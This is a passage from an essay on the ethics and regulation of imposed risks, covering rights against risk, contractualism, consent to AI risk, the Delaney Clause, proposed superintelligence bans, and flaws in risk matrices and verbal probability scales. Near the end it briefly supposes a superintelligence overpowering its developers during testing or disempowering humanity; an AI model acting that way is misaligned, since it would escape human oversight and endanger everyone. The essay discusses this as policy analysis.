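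An absolute right against risk would forbid almost everything, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of dying, and so would violate the rights of thousands of people. Requiring consent doesn't help much because, as Hansson points out, everyone could block everyone else. A resident could veto other people's driving, and the drivers could veto the resident's coal fire because of its smoke. A ban on driving would also restrict drivers, who have rights too. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) argues that an ethics of risk must take account of the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people who face them.

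Hansson therefore treats the right as one that other considerations can override, and calls the task of saying when they do the "exemption problem".

### Thresholds and compensation

The simplest exemption is a threshold, such as 1 in a million, below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick saw that this fits badly with the rights tradition he was discussing, in which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a theft of any size violates rights, it is hard to see why a risk must reach some minimum probability to do so. Hansson concludes that any such threshold would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

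A threshold also has the strange implication that the man with the gun would have done nothing wrong if his chance of killing the stranger were 1 in 2 million, which is within the limit. Nozick suggested that Russian roulette differs from driving because it produces nothing of value and isn't an important part of ordinary life. But then the permission to drive depends on the benefits of driving as well as the size of the risk. The threshold could rise with the benefit, so that an ambulance driver may impose more risk than a joyrider. This is more plausible, but it brings back much of the weighing of harms against benefits that rights are supposed to restrain.

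David McCarthy, who defended a right against risk in the 1990s, thought people could sometimes infringe that right if they paid compensation. A driver might pay everyone he endangers, whether or not he hits them. If a life is worth $10 million, a 1 in a million risk of death is worth $10. A single drive exposes each resident to a far smaller risk, so the driver would owe thousands of strangers a fraction of a cent each. Finding and paying them would cost far more than the debt, and driving would again be practically impossible. If he instead paid only the people he injured, he couldn't compensate anyone he killed.

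The largest disasters make this problem worse, because human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that nobody could realistically repair. A rule like this would also need some limit on probability, since it would otherwise forbid driving, which can cause deaths that nobody can repair. Even full compensation isn't consent if the recipient had no chance to refuse.

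### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson proposes letting people exchange risks, a solution he reaches by correcting simpler rules. If a risk only had to bring someone a greater benefit, a factory could poison its neighbours to enrich its customers. If it had to benefit each person at risk directly, nobody could drive, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's trip. But the pedestrian may drive too, and letting everyone drive can leave each person better off.

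People can also exchange different kinds of risk. A woman might live near a factory whose product she never uses, while a distant factory that makes something she does use endangers other people. Hansson also requires the exchange to be fair, because both classes could benefit from a society that gives one class safe jobs and most of the wealth, and gives the other dangerous jobs that leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside society. The resulting rule allows a risk only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

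This explains why driving is usually permissible and the man's game isn't. It is much less clear what the rule allows in harder cases, because people disagree about what share of the benefits is fair. Hansson himself calls the proposal preliminary. Reciprocity is also weak where a few organisations can endanger everybody and nobody else can impose a comparable risk on them, so those organisations would have to share the benefits widely instead. The rule doesn't require consent either, so someone who would happily give up cars to be rid of traffic can still be exposed to its risks.

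### What people would have agreed to

Another approach is to ask what people would accept if they were designing a society without knowing their own place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts the answers of John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the one with the highest expected well-being.

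The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about risk. Suppose a technology would greatly improve everyone's life but has a 1 in a billion chance of killing everybody. People who looked only at the worst outcome would refuse it however small the chance, while people who averaged over the outcomes might well accept it. Hansson objects that if everyone agrees only because they all follow the same rule, the rule already determines the answer and their agreement adds nothing. Also, a person who would have agreed under imaginary conditions hasn't actually agreed.

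### Each person's prospects, or the victims' fate

Contractualism, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it, holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses Scanlon's example of a television worker who is receiving agonising electric shocks and whose rescue would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Contractualists would rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

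In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) thinks contractualism is in some ways well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of a harm that nobody may inflict on them directly. But contractualists disagree about when to assess people's complaints about a risk. Those who take the *ex ante* view look at each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while those who take the *ex post* view look at how the people who end up worst off will have fared.

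Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case about a virus that will otherwise kill a million children. A safe vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others, so about 1,000 children would die. Rüger (2018) gives the reasoning for a single child in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to her and the risky one 9.99. Anyone who cared only about her would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. On the ex post view, the safe vaccine is better, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child who loses the use of a leg.

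A strict ex post view brings back the paralysis problem. Some people will certainly die on the roads next year, and their complaints will be stronger than those of anyone who would merely have found life without cars inconvenient.

The ex ante view has troubling results too. Rüger imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, mildly but permanently disfiguring the people in them. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists would save that person. If nobody can see inside, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box and, on Rüger's figures, has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box (9.62 out of 10, compared with 9.52). The ex ante view would then permit letting one person die to spare others a much smaller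 harm, only because nobody knows who that person is.

Frick accepts that people's prospects can't settle every case. His example is a mine where the money needed to rescue one trapped man could instead cut each future miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. With 100 future miners, Frick would rescue the trapped man, although this means two more expected deaths. With 1,000 future miners, the rescue would mean twenty more expected deaths, and Frick concedes that the number of lives should then count as well. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of risky but useful activities.

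### Eight billion small risks, or one risk to everyone

These disagreements matter most for risks to the whole world. One technology might give each of 8 billion people an independent 1 in a million chance of dying, while another might have a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone at once.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
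| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| What is likely to happen | Between about 7,800 and 8,200 deaths | No deaths |
| Worst realistic outcome | A few hundred more deaths than expected | 8 billion deaths |

Neither a limit on each person's risk nor a limit on expected harm distinguishes between the two technologies, even though using the first would almost certainly kill thousands of people and using the second would almost certainly kill no one.

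Hansson gives a reason not to rely on expected deaths here. If seat-belt laws cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. For the independent risks, 8,000 deaths is likewise a good forecast, but under the shared risk either no one dies or all 8 billion people do, and 8,000 is only the weighted average. If everyone dies, no later decision can balance out the loss.

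The technologies are equivalent on the ex ante view because everyone's prospects are the same. On the ex post view, the independent risks are much harder to justify because thousands of people will have the strongest possible complaint. Steuwer tests the shared risk with a smaller case, in which a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. The government can avoid the risk only by doing something that is certain to make one man in Florida lose his leg. Even the person who fares worst in California has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, so the man in Florida has the stronger complaint. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists should permit the gas. They would forbid an option certain to kill one random Californian, even though the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

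Victor Tadros defends part of this difference by arguing that we have a special reason to avoid an action that is sure to kill someone. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die too. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) rejects the most popular versions of both views and thinks we should sometimes prioritize preventing a small risk of serious harm to many people.

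An ethics built to protect individuals can give less weight to preventing extinction than a simple count of expected deaths would. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a philanthropist who can either save ten patients from certain death or fund AI security research that would halve a 1 in a million risk of an AI catastrophe killing a country of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but it would lower each citizen's risk by only 1 in 2 million, so each citizen has a very weak claim compared with a dying patient's. Curran argues that work to protect people in the far future faces the same difficulty on both the ex ante and the ex post view.

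However, Curran's philanthropist didn't create the danger. A right against imposed risk restricts people who cause a risk more than people who fail to reduce it. Someone could therefore agree that the patients come first and still hold that nobody may create a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone in the country without the country's permission.

### Writing rights into the limits

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that numeric tolerances tend to favour general welfare and outcomes over individual liberty and fair procedures. But they note that regulators can build other principles into the tolerances. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

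A limit on the risk to any one person can protect the repairman. If nobody may face more than a 1% chance of death without agreeing to it, the manager can't order him into the machine room. The manager could still release the gas, because each neighbour's risk is only 0.1%, but the expected number of deaths would be about nine higher than if the repairman were sent in. A regulator could also require that no group bear more than, say, twice the average risk, which would prevent some of the unfairness in Hansson's two-class society.

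A limit of 1 in a million per person would allow both worldwide risks. A set of limits like the earlier one, which allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand or more deaths and a 1 in 100 million chance of a million or more, can also rule out both. The technology with independent risks breaks the first limit because it is practically certain to kill over a thousand people. The technology with a shared risk meets the first limit but exceeds the second by a factor of 100.

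Numbers can therefore express several of the protections that people want from rights, but setting a numeric limit on a risk doesn't mean that the people exposed to it have agreed. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as a separate ground for accepting a risk, alongside numeric limits.

### Asking eight billion people

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses consent in his case against the leading AI companies. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge begins to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump across. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe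 from GPT-5, and far more lives were at stake. Unlike the driver, who at least asked his passengers, Altman had asked few or none of the 8 billion people he might be endangering.

Häggström recognises that the comparison is lopsided in one respect, because five minutes is a trivial gain, while a useful AI model might do a great deal of good. A passenger having a heart attack might tell the driver to jump. But this makes the driver's question more important, since how much risk is worth running depends on what the passengers need and value.

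OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper. The fact that it didn't destroy the world doesn't show that the release was permissible. In Hansson's example, an engineer lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The decision is wrong even if the bridge holds.

If GPT-5 had a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which Häggström thinks deserves very serious weight. Counting 10^16 possible future people would raise the toll to 10 billion. But because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, he won't call the release forbidden on expected deaths alone. In any case, he believes the risk from current AI development is far larger, well into double-digit percentages.

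The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and has given his own as 2%. Häggström warns against allowing that much risk with each new release, because the risks would add up. Consent is also a problem, because one person's Faust parameter can't settle what risk others should run, and if everyone had a veto, the limit would be the lowest figure among 8 billion people.

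Häggström doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can simply be extended to AI. If every person could refuse, large engineering projects would become impossible, but without the right to refuse, there would be no informed consent. He calls instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither condition is met, and cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow the race to superintelligence.

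The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Public support would be required even if scientists agreed that the risk was tiny.

The statement doesn't define "strong" or say whose support counts. A vote in the United States would include only about 4% of the world's population. Even a worldwide vote with 70% in favour would leave 2.4 billion people who hadn't agreed. Democracies often overrule minorities, but the losers can usually campaign to reverse the decision, which they couldn't do after extinction.

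Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to. A surgeon who tells a patient only that an operation carries "some risk" hasn't obtained informed consent if the chance of death is 10%. Likewise, the public couldn't give informed consent to an AI project without being told whether its developers would accept a 1 in a million or a 1 in 10 chance of extinction. People who object to numeric tolerances because nobody has consented to the risk therefore have a reason to want the number published before any vote.

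## Could the tolerance be zero?

Nobody has to consent to a risk that doesn't exist, so some people would set the tolerance for an AI catastrophe at zero. But people use the phrase "zero tolerance" for three different policies:

| Policy | Example outside AI | What an official has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-tolerance rule: nobody may do anything that carries any risk of the harm | None in a pure form | Whether the risk is exactly zero |
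| Outright ban: nobody may do a named thing, however small the risk | Making chemical weapons | Whether somebody did it |
| Conditional ban: nobody may do a named thing until stated conditions hold | Selling a new medicine | Whether the conditions hold |

A literal zero-tolerance rule would forbid nearly everything. Even a hospital's scheduling software has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and nobody could prove otherwise, because any proof might contain a mistake. Holding AI back also carries some risk, because a withheld model might have helped to stop a pandemic. If every option carries some risk, the rule forbids them all and can't be used to choose between them.

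The two kinds of ban avoid this problem because officials don't have to show that a risk is zero. An inspector who finds a factory making nerve gas doesn't need to calculate the chance that somebody will use the gas. A regulator can approve a medicine after successful trials even though it will harm a few patients.

### The Delaney Clause

American food law has used zero tolerance for longer than almost any other field. In 1958, Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960, and later one for animal drugs. *Appendix III* of a 1977 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that no other US law on toxic substances left regulators so little discretion.

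The clause rested on the principle that nobody should accept any risk from a carcinogen deliberately added to food. In practice, it banned an additive outright once the FDA showed that the additive caused cancer in laboratory animals. The FDA did not have to show that the risk to people was above zero.

In *Public Citizen v. Young*, the appeal judge Williams (1987) reviewed why Congress chose such a rigid rule for colourings. About 250,000 Americans were dying of cancer each year. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, testified that "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He argued that because people couldn't avoid some carcinogens, it was more important to keep out the unnecessary ones. Delaney thought colourings had no value except "eye appeal". Some scientists wanted the FDA to be able to permit minute amounts, but the House committee refused.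 Flemming said his department would ask Congress to change the law if researchers later found a sound way to set safe doses.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similar premise about AI, that nobody can reliably estimate the risk, and conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people on the basis of such estimates. Flemming concluded that the government should ban the substance, but unlike them, he had an experiment showing that it could cause the harm.

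Even this Congress didn't try to remove every carcinogen from food. Witnesses told it that eggs, milk and coffee contained suspect substances. The 1958 law exempted ingredients that experts generally recognised as safe, and the experts could rely on long experience to judge those in use before 1958.

### Smaller traces and safer pesticides

In the 1950s, chemists could typically detect a contaminant at around one part per million. By the 1980s they could find many at one part per billion or less, so a food that once seemed free of a carcinogen could fail a new test even though its contents hadn't changed. Scientists were also identifying more carcinogens. A cosmetics industry association told the court in *Public Citizen v. Young* that 37 were known to affect humans in 1978, up from 4 in 1958, and more than 500 were known to affect animals.

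The rules for livestock drugs show how better detection made it harder to take "zero" literally. In 1962, Congress allowed farmers to use carcinogenic drugs such as DES, a synthetic hormone that fattens cattle, as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods* explains that the FDA may forbid such a drug if no method can "reliably measure and confirm" whether harmful residues reach the "no residue" level. Although the rule was meant to have no numeric tolerance, the FDA came to define that level using a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million rather than zero.

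The Delaney Clause had a perverse effect on pesticides. Regulators could weigh risks against benefits for residues on raw crops, but the clause applied if processing concentrated a residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, as can happen when tomatoes become paste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the clause against new pesticides while older ones stayed on the market, many of them approved before companies had to test thoroughly for cancer.

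In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a National Research Council committee found that a zero-risk standard kept older, riskier pesticides in use and blocked safer ones. Suppose an old fungicide carries a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 and a new one 1 in 10 million. A regulator that rejects the new one because its risk isn't zero leaves people with a risk a thousand times as high. The committee estimated that a limit of 1 in a million, applied to old and new pesticides on both raw and processed food, would remove about 98% of the cancer risk from the pesticides it analysed.

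### How the courts kept the rule at zero

By then the FDA was also trying to soften the clause. Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* describes how, in June 1985, the agency began to accept some risk from carcinogens as long as it was minimal. The next year it approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users:

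| | Lifetime cancer risk | Expected cases if all 240 million Americans used it |
|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion at worst | 0.01 |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million at worst | 27 |
| The FDA's proposed limit | 1 in a million | 240 |

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The court assumed the estimates were right and agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut every 250 days would be riskier than using either dye, because peanuts may legally contain small amounts of a natural carcinogen. But the court ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause barred both dyes, since Congress had made no exception for tiny risks.

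The FDA also argued that a substance with a trivial risk didn't "induce cancer" in the legal sense. According to a Justice Department brief, the FDA reasoned that Congress hadn't expected the 1958 clause to seriously affect the food supply. The court rejected this argument too, but Williams warned that the rule could make people less safe. A company barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a 1 in 20 million risk might switch to a legal dye that was poisonous in some other way and carried a 1 in 10 million risk.

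The EPA tried a similar exception for four pesticides in processed food, and another appeals court struck it down in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Only Congress could change the rule, and in 1996 it did for pesticides. The Food Quality Protection Act requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from residues on raw and processed food. The House committee responsible for the bill expected the EPA to interpret this as a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in a million, so the Act in effect replaced zero with a numeric tolerance for pesticides.

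The Delaney Clause still covers additives and colourings, although several newspapers reported that Congress had abolished it. Under the clause, the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a bright red dye in sweets and medicines, in January 2025. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye. The FDA had already been studying its link to thyroid tumours in rats when the court decided *Public Citizen v. Young*. The agency banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 but left it in food for another 35 years, until consumer groups petitioned. When it revoked the approval, the FDA said that the tumours arose through a hormonal process specific to male rats, and that the evidence didn't show a danger to people.

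### The case for a rigid rule

Defenders of the Delaney Clause can question the estimate that makes it look absurd, a risk of 1 in 19 billion from a dye. The scientists had to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and the court noted that choosing between assumptions is partly a matter of policy. The cosmetics association, which wanted to sell the dyes, had produced its own assessment. If a low enough estimate could save a product, companies would have the same incentive to underestimate risk as the German banks that understated their borrowers' risk of default. Under the Delaney Clause, a low estimate could not save a dye once an appropriate test showed that it caused cancer.

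The rule was also simple to apply, because officials needed a valid animal study and didn't have to model how much lipstick people swallow. Critics complained that it prevented scientists from using their judgement. Flemming replied that scientists had full discretion to decide whether a substance caused cancer in animals. They lost that discretion only in setting a safe dose, which he believed they had no reliable basis for doing. The rule left any decision to accept more risk to elected politicians.

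But even a rule that is hard to argue around can be easily delayed. The 1960 law let companies keep selling existing colourings for two and a half years while they finished testing, and let the government extend the deadline. Ten colourings still had only provisional approval when Public Citizen's second lawsuit began, about 25 years later. Much of the delay came from better but slower tests. Still, if a finding of cancer automatically leads to a ban, officials who think the ban is pointless have a reason to keep studying the question.

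### What the AI proposals would forbid

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and there is strong public support (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026, a summary of a bill to stop the building of AI data centres). The signatories don't ask for proof that the risk is zero.

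The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains both kinds of ban. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has enough staff and clear rules. The EU's AI Act uses about the same threshold.

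An outright ban needs a definition that officials can apply, and the sponsors have used at least two. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 3 September) defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. Stan reports that the bill the sponsors introduced three weeks later covers AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equals but does not surpass skilled people at programming, translation and law might be illegal under the earlier wording but legal under the later one. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it is likely to try.

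Critics of the bill have focused on its list of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The traits, which the bill describes as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Since the sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw frontier developers' current models. Reason also objects to criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

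The bill's phrase "could lead to" comes closest to a literal zero-tolerance rule, because it sets no minimum probability. The list of traits makes the rule easier to enforce, but some of the traits need numeric thresholds of their own. For example, METR recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. According to Reason, people could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating the research.

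Other critics object to how long the ban would last and where it would apply. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere, but their ban would take effect whether or not other countries had signed.

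Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Someone who believes this hardly needs to choose between zero and a small numeric tolerance, because the risk from superintelligence would exceed any limit a regulator might plausibly set. Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

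Campaigners for "red lines" want governments to agree on things that AI must never do and things that nobody may do with it. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit the source of risks considered too serious to manage. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". Governments could at least write "No AI may launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision" into military procedures, but "No AI may pose an unacceptable risk" wouldn't work as a red line because someone would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

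The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio seems to want a tolerance close to zero but still above it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that extinction would be so catastrophic that, for risks of this kind, people should "make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". In ordinary speech, "infinitesimal" means extremely small, which could be 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion. He also suggests that a perfectly coordinated world could avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of creating uncontrolled AI, which again allows some risk without specifying how much.

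### Where the comparison with food breaks down

Food companies could usually replace a forbidden dye, so the ban cost them little. But they couldn't replace saccharin, which in 1977 was the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Many diabetics and dieters depended on it. That year, after studies had linked saccharin to bladder cancer in rats, the FDA proposed to ban it. Within months, Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later concluded that the rats' tumours arose in a way that didn't apply to humans.

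People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases would not see today's AI as an adequate substitute, so a ban would face far more pressure than the clause did over lipstick. A ban that blocked new models but left old ones on sale could also have the same side effect as the pesticide rule, because it might keep out a model with much better safeguards. This problem may be smaller for AI, because older models are usually less capable and so less dangerous in that respect, whereas an old pesticide could be both less effective and more toxic.

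The evidence triggering a ban would also be weaker. A tumour in a rat is direct evidence that a substance can cause the harm the Delaney Clause is meant to prevent. A test showing that a model can automate AI research is evidence only that the model might contribute to a catastrophe through several further steps. Toxicologists can also give an animal a huge dose and end the experiment safely, but there may be no safe way to run the equivalent experiment on a superintelligence, because a system able to overpower its developers might do so during the test.

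On the other hand, one of the strongest criticisms of the Delaney Clause, that it barred dyes whose estimated risks were tiny, has much less force against a ban on superintelligence. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 is over 70 million times the estimated cancer risk from Orange No. 17. There is no way to check the superforecasters' estimate, but nobody has shown that the true risk is negligible.

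A conditional ban also needs criteria for lifting it. Scientists can't agree that superintelligence would be safe unless they have some idea of how much risk counts as safe. If they insist on zero risk, the ban will never end. If they would accept a 1 in a million chance of extinction, they have a numeric tolerance, even if they never write it down.

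## Do verbal scales and risk matrices avoid the problems of numbers?

A developer that accepts some risk but doesn't want to state a probability can use categories instead. It can call a risk "low", or place it on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood categories against severity categories. Categories avoid false precision, and people can agree on them quickly. But they can rank risks in the wrong order, and people often take the same word to mean very different probabilities.

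### How a risk matrix works

The US Department of Defense uses a well-known matrix in its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012). For each hazard, engineers choose how severe an accident would be and how likely it is during the equipment's life. The cell where the two meet gives the rating:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
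| Probable (1–10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1–1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard gives these percentages as a guide, and an engineer without data can choose a row by its verbal description. The rating then determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a "medium" risk, but only a much more senior official can accept a "high" one.

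The cells are very broad. "Catastrophic" covers any accident that could kill someone, so a 1 in 900,000 chance of one death and a 1 in 1,100 chance of a million deaths are both rated "serious", though the second has about 800 million times as many expected deaths. That breadth hardly matters for a faulty truck, which can't kill a million people, but if an AI developer used the matrix, most of its worst scenarios would fall in one column.

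### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. In the simplest matrix, probability and loss are each measured from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A risk is "high" if it is above both cut-offs, "medium" if above one, and "low" if above neither.

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
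|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
| Risk B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 | Medium |

B's expected loss is nearly twice A's, but a manager who followed the ratings would deal with A first.

Such errors are worst when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Suppose the probability and loss of each risk on a list add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is "low", with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 is "medium", with an expected loss of only 0.09. Every "medium" risk on this list has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. This is because two numbers with a fixed sum have a larger product when they are closer together, and the risks whose probability and loss are closest fall below both cut-offs, which makes them "low". Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases,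 because a manager would do better by choosing at random.

Many companies turn the categories into scores and multiply them, which adds another arbitrary choice. "The Risk of Using Risk Matrices" (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) reviewed 30 papers on matrices in the oil and gas industry. It found that some companies gave the worst category the highest score and others gave it the lowest, and that this choice alone can change the ranking. Suppose likelihood and severity each have five categories. One risk is in the highest category for likelihood and the lowest for severity, while another is in the second-lowest for likelihood and the middle one for severity. If 5 is the worst score, the first risk scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the second scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the second ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst score, the first scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the first ranks as worse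 because a lower total now means a greater risk.

### What a better matrix looks like

Defenders of matrices can reply that a team with 90 hazards and little data needs some way to start. A matrix makes the team consider likelihood and severity separately, and lets everyone see where they disagree. Cox's test also assumes that expected loss is the right measure. Many people would want to give extra weight to the largest disasters, and a matrix can do this if its designers rate the most severe column more strictly.

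Designers can also limit the errors by making the top of every category the same multiple of its bottom. Suppose each likelihood and severity category spans a factor of ten, and the rating rises by one step with each category. A risk rated one step lower than another can still have greater expected harm, but by less than a factor of ten. A risk rated two steps lower can't have greater expected harm.

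The UK government's National Risk Register comes close to this design. In the 2023 edition, the likelihood categories run from under 0.2% to over 25%, and most span a factor of about five. The categories for deaths run from 1–8 to more than 1,000. Readers can see that officials gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance and put it in the highest category for impact. But that category has no upper limit, the same weakness as the military's "catastrophic" column. The register works as well as it does because its categories have numbers attached, so officials still face the difficulty of estimating probabilities.

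### What readers hear in a word

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who led the group, what that meant, he said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

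Kent described the episode in his essay "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964) and proposed giving each phrase a range. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take 12. Some colleagues, whom he called poets, thought such figures would make their judgements look more exact than they were.

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The two don't match:

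| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

A 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst, but the IPCC would call it only "unlikely".

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as intended. In 2009, they gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers were too close to 50%. People typically put "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%, even when they had the official definitions in front of them. Their answers were closer to those definitions when the sentence itself included the numeric range.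 Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages.

In a study of the US intelligence scale with 924 participants, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) found that 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning when the words had no definitions, and 66% did when the numeric range followed the word in brackets. A link to the full table gave no substantial improvement, so if a developer defined "low" only in an appendix, most readers would probably have to guess what it meant.

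The lowest cutoffs on these scales are also well above most proposed tolerances for catastrophes. A risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. European medicine leaflets use words for smaller risks, such as "rare" for a side effect in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 patients, but Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004) found that patients badly misread these words. They told 120 people taking statins about a side effect with a risk of 0.04%. Those who read that it was "rare" put their chance of getting it at 18% on average, 450 times too high, while those who read the figure put it at 2.1%, about 50 times too high.

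### Why Anthropic gave up fixed thresholds

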